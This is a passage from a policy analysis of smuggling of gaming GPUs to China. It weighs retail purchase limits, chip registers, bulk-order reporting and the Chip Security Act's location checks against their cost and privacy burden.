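Customs officers are more likely to trace at least one card from a large seizure. If they found 500 smuggled cards and each had a separate 2.4% chance of being traceable, they could expect to trace 12, and would almost certainly trace at least one. Aarne and Petrie (2025) use the same kind of arithmetic for factory inspections in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. If somebody tampered with 1,000 devices and inspectors tested one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one that had been tampered with.

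Cards in one shipment tend to be either all traceable or all untraceable. A smuggler who strips one card down to its chip will probably strip all 500, so the third link fails for the whole shipment. An average of 50% could mean that careless smugglers leave every number readable and careful ones leave none, in which case tracing would mainly catch the careless ones.

Investigators also have to find the cards. Chinese police have no duty to enforce American export rules, and American investigators cannot simply inspect the stock of a repair shop in Shenzhen. Usable evidence is more likely to come from parcels seized in transit or photographs that show a serial number.

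### Five hundred cards from shops or from a distributor

In the second example, also with invented numbers, a broker wants 500 RTX 5090s within 90 days. Three shop chains each sell one card per customer every 30 days and check ID. One helper can buy three cards from each chain, or nine in all, so the broker needs 56 helpers. If the chains pooled their records and applied a single shared limit, each helper could buy only three cards and the broker would need 167 helpers.

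The last column assumes that each person involved has a 1% chance of exposing the scheme, perhaps by complaining about their pay or talking to the police.

| Route | Purchases | People who buy | Chance that someone exposes the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chains with separate records | 500 | 56 | 43% |
| Three chains with pooled records | 500 | 167 | 81% |
| Pooled records and one card per person for life | 500 | 500 | 99% |
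| One order from a distributor | 1 | 1 | 1% |

At $100 a purchase, the broker pays helpers $50,000 on any of the three retail routes. That is $100 a card, or 1.4% of a $7,000 price. A purchase limit mainly means the broker has to trust more people.

A broker buying from a distributor needs one employee to accept one order. But an invoice for 500 cards, at about $3.5 million, is much easier to notice than 500 receipts that each look like an ordinary sale. The distributor can find a 500-card customer in its own invoices, without help from other firms. Retail limits make bulk buyers harder to recognise because they give those buyers a reason to split their purchases.

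Pooling sales records would let shops recognise one person who bought at three chains, but it wouldn't connect 167 strangers who each stayed within the limit. To connect them, the shops would have to compare phone numbers, payment cards and the end users named on forms. Even then, they would find no link between strangers who paid cash and named themselves as the end users.

Pooling sales records would help distributors more, because a company that split its order among them would have the same owners and bank account each time. A broker could instead set up 20 companies, though each would need an address and someone willing to be its director. Competitors who exchange customer lists also risk violating antitrust law, so a government agency or an independent firm would probably have to hold the records.

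### Limits on cold medicine and handguns

Pharmacies in many American states already pool their sales records for pseudoephedrine, a decongestant. Federal law limits how much one customer can buy because the drug is also the main ingredient of home-made methamphetamine. An electronic system compares buyers' IDs with purchases at other pharmacies and blocks sales over the limit. In 2011 it blocked about 480,000 boxes in 11 states, roughly 3% of what customers tried to buy, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

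Meth-lab incidents did not fall. In Kentucky they rose from 442 in 2008, when tracking began, to 1,758 in 2011. GAO attributed the rise to a simpler recipe and to buyers splitting up their purchases. One Tennessee group of at least eight people used more than 70 false IDs, and the system blocked only one of their purchases. The logs helped police build cases against suspects, but officers in Indiana and Tennessee had found suspects more easily with older systems that reported excess purchases instead of blocking them.

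Virginia limited buyers to one handgun a month from July 1993. Weil and Knox (1996), in *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms*, compared 14,606 traced guns from before and after the change. The Virginian-Pilot reported that Virginia's share of guns seized in north-eastern states fell from 35% to 16%. The limit probably disrupted trafficking from Virginia, but traffickers may have bought guns elsewhere, so total trafficking could have stayed the same. Virginia had repealed the law by April 2012.

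Split purchasing and unrecorded resale are equally obvious ways around limits on graphics cards. The National Academies cite an estimate that 30–40% of gun transactions take place in the secondary market. A card broker has to recruit more people than a meth cook who needs a few boxes, but can also pay them more. Both laws applied to competing shops, whereas a buyer can avoid one chain's card limit by going to a competitor. Nobody could repeat the Virginia study with graphics cards, because it relied on a national system for tracing guns.

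### A shared register

Several proposals would give investigators one place to look up a chip. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to keep a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, so that inspectors could notice if chips went missing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes checking export controls against chip registers and supply-chain audits. In the United States, Michigan congressman Huizenga offered a version of the Chip Security Act for the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let the Commerce Department record the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the Act should require this record, not just allow it.

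A register of gaming cards would mostly fix the second link in the tracing example. An investigator could find a card's whole route with one search, instead of piecing it together from each firm's private records as they must now.

A sales register could be useful without containing any gamer's name. If investigators found 30 cards in Shenzhen and the register showed that 25 had come through the same distributor, they would know to start with that distributor. A register that ended at the retailer would not identify the final buyer, but it would let investigators answer the question that MSI's statement about the five pallets left open.

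The serial number on the board is lost when a smuggler strips the card. Nvidia's driver also reports a separate, unique identifier for each GPU, which probably stays with the chip when a repair shop moves it to another board. Board partners could record this identifier when they test finished cards, but an investigator would have to run the card to read it, so photographs would no longer be enough.

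Second-hand sales are the main problem. Car registers work because an owner needs number plates to drive, but a graphics card works whoever is registered as its owner. Few people who sell a card for cash would bother to report the new owner, and smugglers would not report it at all. Nvidia could stop its driver from running on cards with no registered owner, but this check would inconvenience millions of gamers and be a popular target for hackers.

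### Reports of large orders

The government should require reports of bulk orders because they are a broker's easiest route to cards, and a single invoice can supply 500. A rule could make distributors report any order above 50 cards to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), including the buyer's name, owners and stated use. BIS could then add up orders from different distributors, which no distributor can do alone. Its May 2025 guidance already lists most of the details the agency would need.

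American law has similar rules for other sales. Gun dealers must report anyone who buys two or more handguns within five business days. A shop that takes more than $10,000 in cash for one purchase, or for several related ones, must report the buyer to the tax authorities, so paying cash for two RTX 5090s at $7,000 each should already trigger a report. Splitting cash payments to avoid that report is also a crime. If there were a similar offence for GPU orders, prosecutors could prosecute a buyer for dodging the threshold without having to prove where the cards were going.

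Reports would also avoid the problem that officers in Indiana and Tennessee described, because BIS would hear about a suspicious order even if the distributor refused it.

One objection to reporting large orders is that most are legitimate, since shops restock and PC builders buy cards by the hundred. If BIS received 2,000 reports a year and 20 concerned smugglers, its staff would have to check an average of 100 orders to find one from a smuggler. They could set aside orders from well-known chains, but a smuggler with a friend in a chain's purchasing department could then avoid review.

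American reports would also leave out cards that never enter the United States. Nvidia could require board partners to report those sales, but it would have to overcome their reluctance to share customer lists.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check avoids the resale problem because it tests where the chip is now, whoever owns it. In the version the Chip Security Act calls ping-based, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow reply is less informative because either distance or network congestion could cause the delay. The reply must also carry a digital signature that only that chip can make, or a smuggler could have another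 computer answer from Singapore.

The act would also allow other methods, such as periodic inspections or statements from trustworthy owners that all their chips are accounted for. Rehman points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner who knew the date could move chips around before the inspection.

Supporters such as FDD Action (2026) argue that the act would make export controls more effective. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told one of the act's sponsors that it could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Security is therefore a stronger objection than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed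 Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the mechanisms could give attackers new ways in.

A House committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The act was not yet law on 5 December. The head of one advocacy group estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

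The Chip Security Act would probably not cover gaming cards. The original text, the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined covered chips by export category, which would apparently have included the RTX 5090. But Huizenga's June 2026 version excludes chips that their makers did not design or market for data centres, as well as any chip inside the United States, so an RTX 5090 in a Californian shop would be exempt on both grounds. The Senate Banking Committee's posted text of the GAIN AI Act, another chip-export bill, has the same exception for chips not meant for data centres.

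There are practical reasons to leave gaming cards out of location reporting. A data-centre chip normally runs all day, so it is suspicious if one stops reporting. A gaming card stops whenever its owner turns off the PC, and a smuggler could keep one offline for good. Huizenga's version also says that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch, so a card that never reported would keep working. Honest owners would have a device in their homes that regularly reported its location.

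### Leaving gaming cards alone

Aarne and Petrie think that an international agreement on AI chips could probably exempt consumer GPUs. In their view, the drawbacks of restrictions could outweigh the benefits, a stockpile large enough to matter would be visible, and nobody could recall the cards already sold. They would tolerate some people getting small amounts of computing power outside the agreement's controls, because this would probably not stop governments from overseeing the most powerful models.

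Consumer GPUs are a concern because some could substitute for controlled data-centre chips, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. China's demand for these GPUs may also grow as other supplies shrink. Faisal notes that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200 data-centre chips in China.

"Leaving gaming cards alone" could mean that the government keeps the export licence requirement but asks nothing of shops, or that it drops the licence requirement too. The difference is large because an RTX 5090 has a total processing performance (TPP, the speed measure in the export rules) of 6,704, compared with about 15,800 for an H100 data-centre chip.

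If smugglers move 4,000 to 20,000 RTX 5090s a year, the range suggested earlier, that would equal 1,700 to 8,500 H100s. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would buy about 71,000 H100s at the price EarthMade allegedly paid for its servers. Even the high estimate for gaming cards is only 12% of that.

Without a licence requirement, Chinese companies could order directly from board partners. If they bought 448,000 RTX 5090s a year, equal to 1% of the world's desktop card shipments in 2025, they would get the same TPP as 190,000 H100s, though the cards would be much less useful for large training runs. The stockpile argument is also weaker here, because buyers who are allowed to stockpile cards don't need to hide them. So the fairly strong case for asking less of shops doesn't extend to dropping the licence requirement.

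### Privacy, cost and computing power

Retail checks cost little money. If American shops sell 100,000 RTX 5090s a year, which is a guess, and each form takes an employee ten minutes at $30 an hour, the checks would cost $500,000 a year, or $5 a card, on sales of $700 million.

The checks are harder on privacy. If 1% of those cards were going abroad illegally, shops would collect names and addresses for 99,000 honest purchases to cover 1,000 suspicious ones. If the checks deterred half of the illegal purchases, they would keep 500 cards out of China. Those 500 cards have about as much combined TPP as 27 servers with eight H100s each, the size of one order that EarthMade allegedly shipped to Kuala Lumpur in 2024.

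A distributor would achieve the same result by refusing one order for 500 cards, and would need information about one company instead of 100,000 shoppers. The comparison is crude, because some brokers would go to shops if distributors became stricter. But it is a good reason to start with large orders and add checks at the counter only if there is evidence that smugglers have started buying from shops.

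Shops could also keep less data about buyers. A shop that only enforces a 30-day limit can delete its records after 30 days, while one that wants to help with tracing has to keep them for years. To recognise a repeat buyer, a shop can store a code computed from the licence number and a secret key instead of the number itself. The same licence always produces the same code, but a thief without the key cannot recover the number. The key is necessary because licence numbers are short enough for a thief to try them all. Chains that shared a key could enforce a joint limit without exchanging names, though investigators who later found a card in Shenzhen could not get a name from the code alone.
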